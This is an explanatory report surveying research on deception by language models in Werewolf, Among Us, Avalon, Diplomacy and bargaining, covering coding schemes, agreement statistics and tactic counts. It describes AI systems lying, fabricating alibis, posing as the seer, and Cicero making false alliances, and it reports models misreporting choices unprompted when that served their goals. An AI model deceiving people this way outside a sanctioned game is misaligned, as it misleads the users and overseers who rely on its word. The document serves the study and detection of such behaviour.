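# Deception tactics of language models in social deduction and negotiation games

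## The games, and what counts as deception in them

In social deduction games, a few players hold a secret role and the rest try to work out who they are. Since the early 2020s, researchers have had large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play these games, along with the alliance game Diplomacy and simple bargaining tasks. Because the rules determine what each player knows and a computer logs every message and move, researchers can compare what a player said with what that player knew. This is often impossible in ordinary conversation, where there may be no way to establish what a speaker knew.

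Researchers have catalogued a growing number of tactics, such as vague answers, false alibis, counter-accusations, broken promises and invented rival offers. A tactic here is a type of deceptive or persuasive move defined in a coding scheme, which is a list of such moves with rules for labelling them. Researchers want to know how often models use each tactic, whether it helps them win, and whether people play the same way.

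### Five games

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, invented Werewolf, also known as Mafia, in 1986. The werewolves know one another, while the villagers, who outnumber them, know only their own roles. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) built a version for language models with eight players: four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who learns one player's role each night and a doctor who protects one player. At night the werewolves choose a victim, and by day the survivors argue and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf, and the werewolves win if they equal the other players in number. A werewolf whom the others recognise will probably not survive the vote, so the role requires deception. House rules vary and affect which lies can succeed. In *Even More Deception* (2026), the moderator announces a night death without revealing the victim's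 role, so a false claim about the dead player can go uncorrected.

Among Us, originally a video game, sets the same conflict on a map. Crewmates do small tasks while impostors try to kill them unnoticed. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) uses a text version in which players see only what is in their own room, so an impostor knows things about a killing that the others have to reconstruct. Whoever finds a body can call a meeting, where the survivors talk and then vote in private. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or expelling all the impostors, and the impostors win when they equal the crewmates in number. Here too, deception is part of the assigned role, but the lies concern places and times, which another player may be able to check.

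Avalon, an Arthurian variant of The Resistance, takes five to ten players and eliminates none of them during play. A leader proposes a team for a quest, everyone votes on the proposal, and the team members then secretly play cards for success or failure. One failure card usually sinks the quest, and evil wins after three failed quests. The evil players generally know one another and must pass as good to get onto teams. Werewolves, mafiosi, impostors and Avalon's evil players all have what this literature calls deceiver roles, which players must hide to win. Avalon also requires concealment from Merlin, a good player who knows who most of the evil players are. He must hide that knowledge because evil can still win at the end by naming him.

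In Diplomacy, seven players run the great powers of Europe before the First World War. There are no secret roles and everyone can see the whole board, but players can hide their intentions. They negotiate in private and write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect simultaneously. An attack usually needs support from a second unit, often a neighbour's, so players need allies. The rules don't bind allies to their promises, so deception is allowed but not required. A player who trusts the wrong neighbour leaves a border unguarded.

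In two-party bargaining, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price or a contract. Each has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away, and neither knows the other's. Each side gains if the other misjudges its reservation price. For example, a buyer who could pay 60 does better if the seller thinks the buyer's limit is 45. Many bargaining prompts give the model its limit and ask for a good deal without mentioning honesty or deception.

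### How a language model takes a turn

A program runs the game. On each player's turn, it sends the model a block of text, called the prompt, and reads the reply. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, a separate instance of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.2, controls each player.

The role prompt gives the model its identity, the rules of the game and the conditions for winning. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), for example, uses prompts that include a player name, a role and the player's private notes. A summary of the game so far follows. The model needs this summary more than a person would, because the only information it has from earlier calls is what the program includes in the new one. If the summary omits who was in Storage two rounds ago, the player has in effect forgotten it.

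The model then writes private reasoning, which the researchers keep but the other players never see, followed by a public message, a vote or a move. Milkowski and Weninger have each player fill in three fields: a condensed memory of recent events, a thinking process and an action chosen from a menu. During a task phase, the menu includes actions such as walking to the next room or, for impostors, killing someone. During a meeting, players can only speak, and they vote after three rounds of talk. Agarwal and colleagues instead have players bid for speaking turns with an urgency score from 0 to 10, and higher bidders tend to speak earlier.

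Players' private reasoning needs careful interpretation as evidence of deception. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, describes experiments in which models' written explanations did not match what had driven their answers. A private note that lays out a plan to frame someone is good evidence of a plan, but the absence of such a note is much weaker evidence that there was none. In the Among Us games, public silence is also ambiguous because the program logs a missing reply as an abstention. A player that seems to be keeping quiet about a murder may simply have produced a broken answer.

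The role prompt also determines how much a lie reveals about the model. *WOLF* instructs its werewolves to conceal their identities and mislead the others. A lie from one of them shows that the model can follow that instruction, and perhaps how well, but gives little evidence of whether it would lie without being told to. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) provides better evidence of that by studying misleading messages from models whose prompts set a goal and leave the means open. Diplomacy falls in between, since a prompt can simply state the rules and let the model discover that betrayal is advantageous.

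### Deception, lie and bluff

Deception means saying or doing something to make another player believe what the deceiver thinks is false. A lie is one form of deception, a statement that the speaker wants others to believe but that contradicts what the speaker has observed or been told by the game.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses seventeen definitions of lying and seven of deception. On the most widely accepted definition of lying, a liar makes a statement he believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement can turn out to be true. In a Sartre story, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He has lied because he believes this is false, even though the comrade happens to be there. A person can also deceive without lying. For example, when Mary's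 boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it is misleading because she went on a date with her ex last night.

The encyclopedia's standard definition counts an act as deception only if the victim ends up with the false belief. This report also counts failed attempts, because game transcripts show what players said and how they voted but seldom what they believed.

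One objection to calling a language model deceptive is that it may have no beliefs or intentions. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, regardless of what happens inside the system. Taylor and Bergen borrow a similar approach from research on animal behaviour. They call a model's output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, from its training data or the text it has been given, and if a credulous listener who acted on it would help the model towards the goal in its prompt. The words "believes" and "intends" can be read in this behavioural sense throughout, since describing a model's tactics doesn't require it to have beliefs or intentions in any fuller sense.

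A bluff is a false or unsupported signal of strength, such as an invented price limit or rival offer. It can be made without words, as when Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed people into folding. In bargaining, it is usually a statement such as "That is the highest I can go." The philosopher Thomas Carson thinks such a statement is not always a lie. If two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits, and each knows that the other does, then neither is vouching for the truth of what he says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, a notorious liar could not lie to anyone who distrusts him, a result Carson finds unacceptable in a rival definition. A simpler rule that ignores whether the speaker vouches for the claim is better for counting lies. Under that rule, a buyer whose prompt sets a limit of 60, and who says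 45 is the ceiling in order to move the seller, has bluffed and lied. If the buyer instead hints at another seller and the prompt doesn't mention one, that is still a bluff, but no known fact contradicts it.

### Mistakes, inventions and dropped promises

Many false statements in a game log are not deceptive. A villager who accuses an innocent neighbour in good faith, for example, is honestly mistaken. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker knew at the time, which the log often leaves unclear. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to judge statements made in Werewolf, therefore includes a "neutral" label for statements whose truth cannot be determined from what the speaker knew.

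Invented claims are harder to classify because language models hallucinate, producing plausible falsehoods with no sign of a purpose behind them. If a player in Among Us announces that Red was in Storage, and nothing in its prompt gives Red's location, the claim could be a frame-up or a hallucination. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that claims strong clinical evidence for an anxiety supplement. The model may have lacked the facts and filled the gap; it may have agreed with the user's apparent belief because training rewarded agreement; or it may have had an objective that the user's false belief would serve. The claim is identical in all three cases, so only evidence about how it was produced can distinguish them.

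One way to get such evidence is to change the reward for a falsehood. In Taylor and Bergen's basic set-up, a model picks option A or B and writes a free-form message about its choice to another player, who then chooses. In one version the two are opponents, so misreporting the choice can help the model. In another, every reward is zero. In a further variant, the other player has already chosen, so the message can't affect the outcome. All 18 models misreported their choices in at least some conditions, and they were generally more likely to do it where it helped them. By this standard, misreports in the zero-reward game are errors, and the increase when points are at stake suggests deception. A single Werewolf transcript doesn't allow this comparison, so there is good reason to be wary of striking examples.

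A broken promise is deception in the sense used here only if the player did not intend to keep it when making it. Park and colleagues describe two cases involving Cicero, the program that Meta built for Diplomacy and tried to train to be largely honest. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England if anyone did so. Because the plan came before the promise, this was a false alliance, an agreement to cooperate that one side does not intend to keep. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and explained afterwards that it had expected Russia to strike first. Park and colleagues count this as a betrayal too, but the attack does not show whether Austria's promise was insincere, because that depends on what Cicero was planning when it made the agreement.

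### A werewolf who says nothing false

A werewolf's statement is not necessarily a lie. Agarwal and colleagues give an example turn that illustrates this. The werewolf's private note reads "Emma is defending me; likely a Villager," and its public message is "Raj's hesitation is suspicious."

The private note is a sensible inference. Suppose that Raj did hesitate and is not the other werewolf. Then the factual part of the public message is true, and the rest is an opinion that any villager might hold. But the werewolf knows who its partner is, so it knows that Raj is innocent, and it wants the other players to think otherwise. The message is therefore deceptive but not a lie, and the same words from a puzzled villager would have been neither. A werewolf can also say things that aren't deceptive at all, such as that five players remain.

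Labelling statements by role can also wrongly mark villagers' statements as honest, because villagers mislead too, or at least report that they do. When *WOLF* asked speakers to judge their own statements in private, werewolves marked 56 of 74 as deceptive (76 per cent) and plain villagers 107 of 150 (71 per cent). Many of the villagers' cases were hedges or cautious omissions. These figures should be treated with great caution because they come from a table covering 324 statements, while the paper's abstract reports 7,320 statements and says werewolves deceive in 31 per cent of turns. Neither set of figures supports using a player's role to label its statements as true or false.

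*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of model-generated Werewolf talk in Chinese, identifies a related problem. Wolves and good players have different things to discuss, so a difference in their language may reflect the topic rather than dishonesty. One wolf in its corpus dismisses two matching inspection reports as "too much of a coincidence." The remark may not be deceptive, since an honest sceptic might say the same, and the study does not verify whether utterances are true.

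### Ordinary players and stage villains

Language models learn about deception from very different kinds of human writing. Records of ordinary games probably contain a lot of hedging, half-remembered alibis and going along with the majority. Other sources include thrillers, villains' speeches and accounts of betrayals that people wrote down because they were exceptional. Park and colleagues discuss the view that models are best understood as playing roles, which vary with the prompt. If so, a model told "you are a werewolf" might use the tactics of a nervous amateur at a party or those of a schemer from a novel. To find out which, researchers need a human baseline, meaning the same measurement on human players in the same or a closely matched game. An elaborate false alibi in a model's transcript is not enough to tell, since human players sometimes invent those too.

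## How deceptive moves are sorted and counted

To measure how often models hedge, deflect or invent alibis, researchers label and count the moves in game logs. Before counting, they decide what to treat as one move, establish what the player knew, choose a label from a coding scheme and check whether another coder would choose the same one. Any of these decisions can change the result, so two studies of the same game can report very different tactic frequencies even if the players behaved alike.

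### What counts as one move

The usual unit is the utterance, one player's message in one speaking turn. Agarwal and colleagues treat each public statement in their Werewolf games, including the reasons players give for their votes, as a separate case. Milkowski and Weninger give each utterance a single label. This is simple, but a message can do several things at once. If an impostor says, "I was in Medbay, and Red has been very quiet," the message is both an alibi and an accusation, and a coder who can assign only one label has to ignore one of them.

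Physical deception needs a different unit of counting. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim et al., 2026) introduces MineAmongUs, a version of Among Us built inside the video game Minecraft. Models that process images as well as text move characters around a 3D map, so an impostor can pretend to do a task in front of others or follow a victim down a corridor. The unit is one player using one tactic in one step, which is a round of decisions by everyone still alive. An utterance can receive several labels, and each adds to the count. For physical moves, an impostor can receive the same label once per step, so following one victim for six steps can add six to the stalking count, where a coder who treated it as a single pursuit would add one.

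### What the player knew

Coders also need some record of the truth. The player's role alone is not enough, but they can check claims about places and times against the game log. As an example of falsification, Milkowski and Weninger describe an impostor who claims to have been in Medbay the whole time but was in Electrical after a killing.

Omissions are harder to identify because the coder has to decide what the player should have mentioned. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that all of them tested for fabricated claims, but only nine tested for omissions. Just three touched on pragmatic distortion, their term for misleading people with true statements through framing or emphasis.

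Agarwal and colleagues rely on the speaker's private verdict on its own statement. The speaker also records how confident it is, what type of deception it used and why. The other players judge the same statement without seeing this record and give a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The program then combines the new score with the old one, giving the new one a weight of 70 per cent. If a player's old suspicion score for someone was 0.2 and the new one is 0.9, the combined score is 0.69.

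The researchers treat the speaker's own answer as the truth when they score the other players' judgments. This answer may capture intentions that an outside coder would miss, but only if the model describes its own purposes accurately. If the other players call a statement honest and the speaker calls it deceptive, the players may have missed a deception, or the speaker may have mislabelled its own statement.

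Ahn and colleagues instead give the coder the roles, the game log and the impostors' private notes, which include a line explaining the purpose of each action. For some actions, the program writes that line. When its killing routine has an impostor follow someone, for example, it inserts the explanation that the impostor is stalking that person to set up a kill, whichever model is playing. This makes physical tactics easier to label, but the stated intention may come from the software rather than the model.

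### Four coding schemes

Diplomacy researchers have a separate list of eight negotiation tactics, but the schemes for classifying deceptive moves in hidden-role games draw largely on older deception research. Interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996, distinguishes three strategies. Falsification means stating something false as fact. Concealment means leaving out a fact that would change the listener's belief. Equivocation means misleading someone through vague or hedged speech without stating a plain falsehood.

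Milkowski and Weninger use these three categories, plus one for missing or garbled output. After testing two language models on a small sample, they chose Google's Gemini as the LLM judge that labels the players' transcripts. Their list has no category for honest speech, so a judge limited to it would have to label a crewmate's honest uncertainty as equivocation, which could inflate the equivocation count.

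Agarwal and colleagues' *WOLF* scheme does include a label for honest statements, "none", alongside four types of deception:

- omission, or withholding relevant information;
- distortion, or exaggerating, minimising or reframing true information;
- misdirection, or drawing attention away from the relevant facts;
- fabrication, or introducing something entirely false.

Omission closely matches concealment, and fabrication closely matches falsification. Equivocation has no direct counterpart because a speaker could reasonably describe a vague answer as any of the other three.

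*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a much longer list, with 37 tactics. Its corpus contains 5,000 utterances from 250 simulated games of a simplified Avalon, with three good players, two evil ones and no Merlin. The paper arranges the tactics in a four-by-four grid, with two or three in each cell. The rows describe how a statement relates to the truth, and the columns describe the speaker's social goal. The table below gives one tactic from each cell.

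| | Cooperative (good players only) | Defensive (either side) | Opportunistic (evil players only) | Adversarial (evil players only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparent** | Evidence sharing | Self-justification | Weaponized candor | Truthful misdirection |
| **Framing** | Strategic uncertainty | Half-truths | Cherry-picking | Strategic omission |
| **Careless of the truth** | Over-explaining | Vague filler | Bullshitting | Confusion tactics |
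| **Counterfactual** | Honest mistake | Deflection | Reverse accusations | Gaslighting |

The columns draw on interpersonal deception theory and on truth-default theory, which holds that people normally presume others are honest. The rows draw on a theory of how speakers manipulate information and on philosophical work, including Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech without concern for the truth. The ten entries in the cooperative column include plainly honest behaviour, although Saad and colleagues call all 37 entries deception tactics. The scheme also ties labels to roles. A good player who mentions only favourable evidence cannot receive the label "cherry-picking", so the scheme is unsuitable for testing whether honest roles mislead in the same ways as deceiver roles.

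MineAmongUs has 23 tactics, or "atoms", 11 physical and 12 verbal. Two of its developers independently labelled impostors' behaviour in the same 48 games, without a shared list of categories. They then kept the categories both had found, merged narrower categories into broader ones and dropped a category only one of them had used. The physical tactics cover blending in, pursuing and killing victims, and managing the discovery of bodies. The verbal ones fall under falsification, concealment and equivocation. Ahn and colleagues relate the tactics to Whiten and Byrne's classification of deception among primates and to Whaley's work on military deception.

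Because the developers already knew their own list of tactics, they asked a doctoral student outside the project to label five of the games from scratch. The student came up with 16 categories. Of the 23 tactics on the developers' list, eight had an exact match, seven fell within broader categories, four overlapped partially and four had no match. This supports the main distinctions but gives less reason to trust the rarest ones, because the four unmatched tactics barely occurred in the five games, if at all.

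### One sentence under each scheme

Milkowski and Weninger's example of equivocation is an impostor who says, "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Under Ahn and colleagues' definitions, this statement fits "hedged speech" because the speaker avoids a position that others could check. Ahn and colleagues classify hedged speech as concealment, and their equivocation category has only two tactics: conceding a small point to gain credibility, and using phrases such as "honestly" or "trust me".

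The right label also depends on the facts. If the speaker killed someone in Storage, the claim not to have seen what happened is a lie, and MineAmongUs coders could add "alibi fabrication", which belongs to falsification. In *WOLF*, a speaker hiding the killing might report an omission, while a crewmate who saw nothing should report no deception. In Saad and colleagues' table, the claim might count as "withholding info" or "vague filler" from an evil player, but as "strategic uncertainty" from a good one.

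In MineAmongUs, Ahn and colleagues also count accusations against innocent players as falsification, even when the accusations contain no false statement of fact. In one of their examples, an impostor suggests that the group should watch Jason because he has been quiet and was close enough to have done it, and both claims about him may well be true.

These differences make it unsafe to compare categories by name. Equivocation accounts for 91 per cent of deceptive utterances in Milkowski and Weninger's games, but at most 1 per cent of coded moves by any of the six models Ahn and colleagues compare. Adding their concealment category still leaves the figure below 4 per cent, so placing hedged speech under a different heading explains only a small part of the gap. The gap may also reflect the broad falsification category, the inclusion of physical moves in the total, and real differences between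 the models.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two coders label the same utterances, the simplest measure of reliability is how often they agree. But they can agree often just by giving nearly everything the same label. Suppose they sort 100 utterances into "equivocation" and "other". Each uses "equivocation" 90 times, and they agree on 86 utterances. Then they agreed on "equivocation" 83 times and on "other" three times, and disagreed 14 times.

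Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for chance by asking how often the coders would agree if each assigned labels at random, but at the same rates as before. Both would choose "equivocation" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time and "other" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement is 82 per cent. Kappa is the improvement on that figure as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

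κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Under a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", so 0.22 is poor.

The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. When one label dominates, it assumes that most items are easy to label and that little of the agreement comes from guessing. For two labels, the expected agreement is twice the product of their average shares, here 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18:

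AC1 = (0.86 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.83

The same labels look unreliable by one measure and very reliable by the other, and which measure matters more depends on the claim. Agreement of 86 per cent is fairly reassuring if researchers are claiming that equivocation dominates, but not if they want to study the rare exceptions. Coders agreed on only three of the 17 utterances that at least one of them labelled "other".

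Saad and colleagues report an extreme case from a check on the quality of written reasoning. An annotator passed all 200 items and an LLM judge passed 199, yet kappa was exactly 0, because two raters who pass almost everything would be expected to agree that often by chance. PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one, was 0.99. Neither number is much evidence of whether the two would recognise the same failures, because only one item was marked as a failure.

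### How reliable the labels are

The studies report very different kinds of agreement.

| Study | Who or what is compared | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milkowski and Weninger | Two human coders | Type of deception in 50 utterances | 73% agreement |
| Milkowski and Weninger | Gemini and human coders | Same | 86% agreement |
| Milkowski and Weninger | Repeated runs of Gemini | Type of deception in the full dataset | κ = 0.83 |
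| Ahn and colleagues | Two developers | 23 tactics at each step | κ = 0.79 |
| Ahn and colleagues | LLM judge and human coders | Same | κ = 0.71 |
| Saad and colleagues | Two annotators | Better of two reasoning records, 100 pairs | κ = 0.94 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Other players and the speaker | Deceptive or not | 52% accuracy |

Milkowski and Weninger's kappa of 0.83 shows that Gemini usually repeats its own labels. A judge can be consistently wrong, so the comparison with people matters more, but it covers only 50 utterances and isn't corrected for chance. The human coders agreed with each other on 73 per cent of utterances. If each had labelled 91 per cent as equivocation, as Gemini did across all the games, they would have agreed on at least 82 per cent. At least one of them therefore used the label less often in the sample than Gemini did overall. Perhaps the sample was unusual,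 or perhaps people see less equivocation than Gemini does.

Ahn and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since they correct for chance and check tactics step by step, but their human coders were the developers who had devised the categories. In one place they attribute the human agreement figure to all 48 games, but elsewhere they say that the second developer's labels were available for only ten. The score also pools all 23 tactics, so good overall agreement reveals little about the rare ones. Across the 192 games in their first experiment, faking tasks, stalking and accusing others make up half of the roughly 11,200 labels, while phrases such as "trust me" account for 19.

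The choice of judge also affects how closely the labels match those of human coders. Ahn and colleagues tested five models as judges of games played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the judges' kappas against human labels ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. They selected the best, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Its kappa fell to 0.62 on two games that Qwen had played, although the human coders agreed with each other slightly more on those games than on the others. A judge that does well on one model's transcripts may therefore do worse on another's.

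The high figure from Saad and colleagues comes from annotators choosing the better of two written analyses of who might be evil, not from labelling tactics. One good player, the Investigator, writes such an analysis in each round. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether each dialogue matched the tactics assigned to it, and the researchers reviewed a sample of the corrected dialogues by hand. Confirming an existing label is easier than choosing one from a list of 37, but only 78 per cent of the dialogues by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 45 per cent of those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed this check in the first round, before correction.

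### From labels to frequencies

The same count can be expressed as several different frequencies. The judge in MineAmongUs found 282 cases of hedged speech in 192 games, which is about 1.5 per game, 2.5 per cent of all coded moves or 6 per cent of verbal ones. Percentages can mislead because they also depend on how often a player makes other moves. If an impostor starts faking more tasks but hedges just as often, hedged speech will make up a smaller share of its moves. Counts per game can mislead too, because longer games give players more time to use every tactic.

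Some counts also reflect how the researchers built the player. Ahn and colleagues use the label "witness-aware kill" when an impostor checks for observers before killing. But their program makes every impostor look behind it before each attempted kill, so this tactic's frequency largely tracks the number of kills. In the first experiment, it had the strongest association with winning of all 23 tactics. This is unsurprising, since impostors can win by killing crewmates. A planning prompt also recommends fake tasks as cover, so the frequency of fake tasks partly reflects how well models follow advice.

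The tactics in Saad and colleagues' corpus were chosen before the dialogue was written, so the corpus cannot show which tactics models choose in play. A program first assigned the roles and generated the teams, votes and quest results. For the opening round, the researchers cycled through pools of tactics to cover them evenly, except in 25 seed discussions that people had labelled. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 picked a tactic for each speaker, given everyone's role and guidance on how tactics should develop. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote a dialogue to fit, and Claude selected or corrected the better one.

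The corpus has 4,000 tactic labels, including 701 for evidence sharing and 22 for hard lying. These counts reflect the pools, the guidance and what GPT-5.2 generated as a suitable scene. GPT-5.2 was writing a script with access to every secret, and it had none of its own to protect. The corpus also can't show whether a tactic works, because the researchers fixed the winner of each game before the dialogue began.

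The dialogue may also be more revealing than real play. Without being told the roles, the Investigator correctly named both evil players at the end of 233 of the 250 games, although the quest results alone identified them in only 12. Saad and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence came from the dialogue. But the models that wrote it were told who was evil, and nearly half of the tactics were available only to evil players. The selection process also helped the Investigator, because when two analyses passed every check, a judge with access to the roles chose the one closer to the truth.

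The corpus is better suited to its main purpose, training models to detect deception. Saad and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The best version named both evil players and nobody else in 18 of 25 unseen games from the corpus, up from 12 before training and the same number as Claude Opus 5.5. On 20 Avalon games played by people, its score for identifying evil players round by round, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 to 0.58. By the end of the game, it named exactly the right pair in seven of these games, up from four before training, but the untrained model did so in eight with a different prompt. Some of what the detector learned from scripted deceivers seems to apply to human players, but the evidence that training improves its final verdict on them is weak.

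## Hiding a role: vague answers, alibis and false role claims

To survive a discussion, a deceiver has to give an account of itself that the others believe, or that at least gives them no reason to vote it out. Suppose Blue, an impostor in Among Us, kills someone in Electrical. Green finds the body and calls a meeting, and the other players ask where Blue was.

Blue could claim to have been in Medbay the whole time. This alibi clears Blue if the others believe it, but anyone who was in Medbay can expose it. Blue could instead mention only that it finished its tasks quickly, leaving out the killing. Or it could say that it passed through Storage at some point and didn't notice much, which is hard to contradict but doesn't clear Blue either.

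Werewolf and Mafia have no map, so players account for their roles instead of their whereabouts. A werewolf can keep quiet about its role, claim to be an ordinary villager or pose as someone with special powers, such as the seer. The villager claim is safe but earns little trust, since anyone can make it. A false seer has to invent a result for each night, and the real seer, if still alive, knows the claim is a lie. In return, the werewolf gains credibility. In Agarwal and colleagues' games, average suspicion of the real seer fell from 57 per cent before it revealed its findings to 49 per cent afterwards.

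The player then has to stick to its story. If the summary in Blue's prompt records the killing in Electrical but not the Medbay alibi, Blue may contradict itself at the next meeting. When someone challenges the story, the player can repeat it, add detail, make it vaguer or accuse the challenger. Extra detail can make a story more convincing, but it also gives the others more to check.

### Vague talk in Among Us

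Milkowski and Weninger measured how often models make these choices in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us. They ran 100 games in each of 11 setups, with four to eight players and varying numbers of impostors. All the players ran on Llama 3.2, and they produced 34,882 usable utterances, about 32 per game.

Gemini, the LLM judge, sorted the utterances by what the speaker was trying to do. About 98 per cent were directives, or attempts to get listeners to do something, as in "Let's all check Electrical next." Statements of fact, which include alibis, denials and reports of what a player saw, made up 1.7 per cent of impostors' utterances and 0.5 per cent of crewmates'. Of the utterances Gemini labelled deceptive, it classed 91.2 per cent as equivocation, 2.2 per cent as falsification and 0.7 per cent as concealment. The remaining 6 per cent were missing or unclassifiable.

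Milkowski and Weninger found no reliable link between any of the tactics and winning. They estimated how the odds of victory changed with each additional use of a tactic, where a ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio was 1.00 for equivocation, 0.96 for concealment and 0.82 for falsification, and none of these differed reliably from 1. The evidence that falsification has no effect is weak, because 2.2 per cent of all utterances would be only about 770 false statements, fewer than one per game. The numbers of impostors and ejections did predict the result, but the amount of talk made almost no difference.

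Milkowski and Weninger conclude that models prefer ambiguity to outright lies, but their two sets of labels suggest that much of this ambiguity was vague proposals about what the group should do next, rather than hedged alibis. A hedged alibi is a statement of fact, and impostors made very few statements of fact. The lack of an honest label suggests that Gemini sorted every utterance into the deception categories. If so, most of the equivocation must have been vague proposals. An impostor might make these to blend in, but an innocent player would make them too.

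This argument depends on the labels for directives, which were inconsistent. Gemini labelled the utterances three times and gave only 41 per cent of them the same label each time. If every run had labelled 98 per cent as directives, at least 94 per cent would have had the same label in all three. At least one run must therefore have labelled far fewer than 98 per cent as directives.

Another reason for doubt is that Gemini also coded the crewmates' speech, and equivocation dominates in both roles. Milkowski and Weninger compare the roles in a chart but give no percentages in the text. Equivocation's share was slightly larger in games the crew won (93.4 per cent) than in games it lost (90.5 per cent), though the overall mix of tactics did not differ reliably between won and lost games. If innocent players "equivocate" about as much as impostors do, the label may mostly reflect how Llama 3.2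 talks.

Games with more ejections also contained more equivocation, with a correlation of 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive under threat. A simpler explanation is that these games contained more talk. Six players can produce 18 utterances in a meeting's three rounds, and a second meeting of four survivors can add 12 more. If 91 per cent of utterances are equivocation in both meetings, the count rises from about 16 to about 27 without anyone becoming more evasive. Milkowski and Weninger also observe that deception increased with the overall amount of communication.

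A better test would compare an impostor's speech before and after someone accuses it. The closest figures in the paper do not show impostors becoming more defensive. Statements of fact made up 1.2 per cent of their speech before an ejection, which is higher than the crewmates' share but lower than the impostors' overall share of 1.7 per cent.

Milkowski and Weninger attribute the apparent preference for vagueness to safety training. They say that training on human feedback penalises obvious falsehoods but often rewards hedging and leaving out uncertain details, so a model that needs to mislead becomes vague. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it because every player had the same training. Llama 3.2 is also small by current standards, and it may have been vague because it lost track of events. Running the same games with a version of the model from before safety training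 would help separate these explanations.

### Omissions and inventions in Werewolf

In Agarwal and colleagues' games, speakers label their own statements and can label them honest, which avoids one problem with the Among Us results. The table shows how often speakers chose each label and how the other players reacted.

| Speaker's own label | Share of listeners who called it deceptive | Average suspicion | Number of statements |
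|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 51% | 57% | 426 |
| Omission | 58% | 62% | 129 |
| Distortion | 36% | 50% | 76 |
| Misdirection | 46% | 55% | 51 |
| Fabrication | 40% | 52% | 28 |

Omissions make up 45 per cent of the deceptive statements and fabrications only 10 per cent. This is weak evidence that models tend to withhold information rather than invent it, because the table pools all the roles, and a seer who keeps quiet about a result to avoid being killed that night may also report an omission. The shares are also rough at best, since the total of 710 statements matches neither of the other totals in the paper, and the paper does not name the model that played.

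In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, listeners called 58 per cent of omissions deceptive but only 40 per cent of fabrications, and they were more suspicious of honest statements than of fabrications. These figures suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion that omissions often go unnoticed while fabrications are easier to catch, though 28 fabrications are too few to establish that fabricating is safer.

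The listeners were generally poor at judging whether statements were deceptive. The paper reports their accuracy as 52 per cent, although its counts of right and wrong judgments give 57 per cent. By the speakers' own labels, 72 per cent of the judgments concerned deceptive statements, so a listener who called everything deceptive would have been right more often. Against such listeners, werewolves did not need very convincing stories to win. They won 70 of the 100 games and villagers won 10, with no declared winner in the rest.

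Keeping a role hidden may still become harder as the game goes on. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52 per cent in the early rounds to 62 per cent by the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45 per cent. But another table in the paper puts villagers' final suspicion of werewolves at 46 per cent, below their suspicion of the seer.

### Posing as the seer

Early language models had trouble hiding a role. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* that werewolves played by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often gave themselves away, even when instructed not to. GPT-4 disguised itself better. Thirteen people who joined games against AI players helped by a separate strategy program still often found the werewolves suspicious, partly because the werewolves tended to vote as a bloc.

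*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recorded which tactics GPT-4 chose in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. This version of the game has one night and one day, and some players can swap roles during the night. The robber, for instance, may swap roles with another player and look at the new role. Before speaking, GPT-4 chose one of six tactics: evidence, accusation or defence, each in an honest or a deceptive form. It made 1,800 choices over 120 five-player games, and the table shows them as percentages for each starting role.

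| Tactic | Werewolf | Villager | Seer | Robber | Troublemaker | Insomniac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evidence | 9.3 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 56.8 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Honest accusation | 11.9 | 33.1 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| Honest defence | 3.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Deceptive evidence | 39.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Deceptive accusation | 24.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
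| Deceptive defence | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

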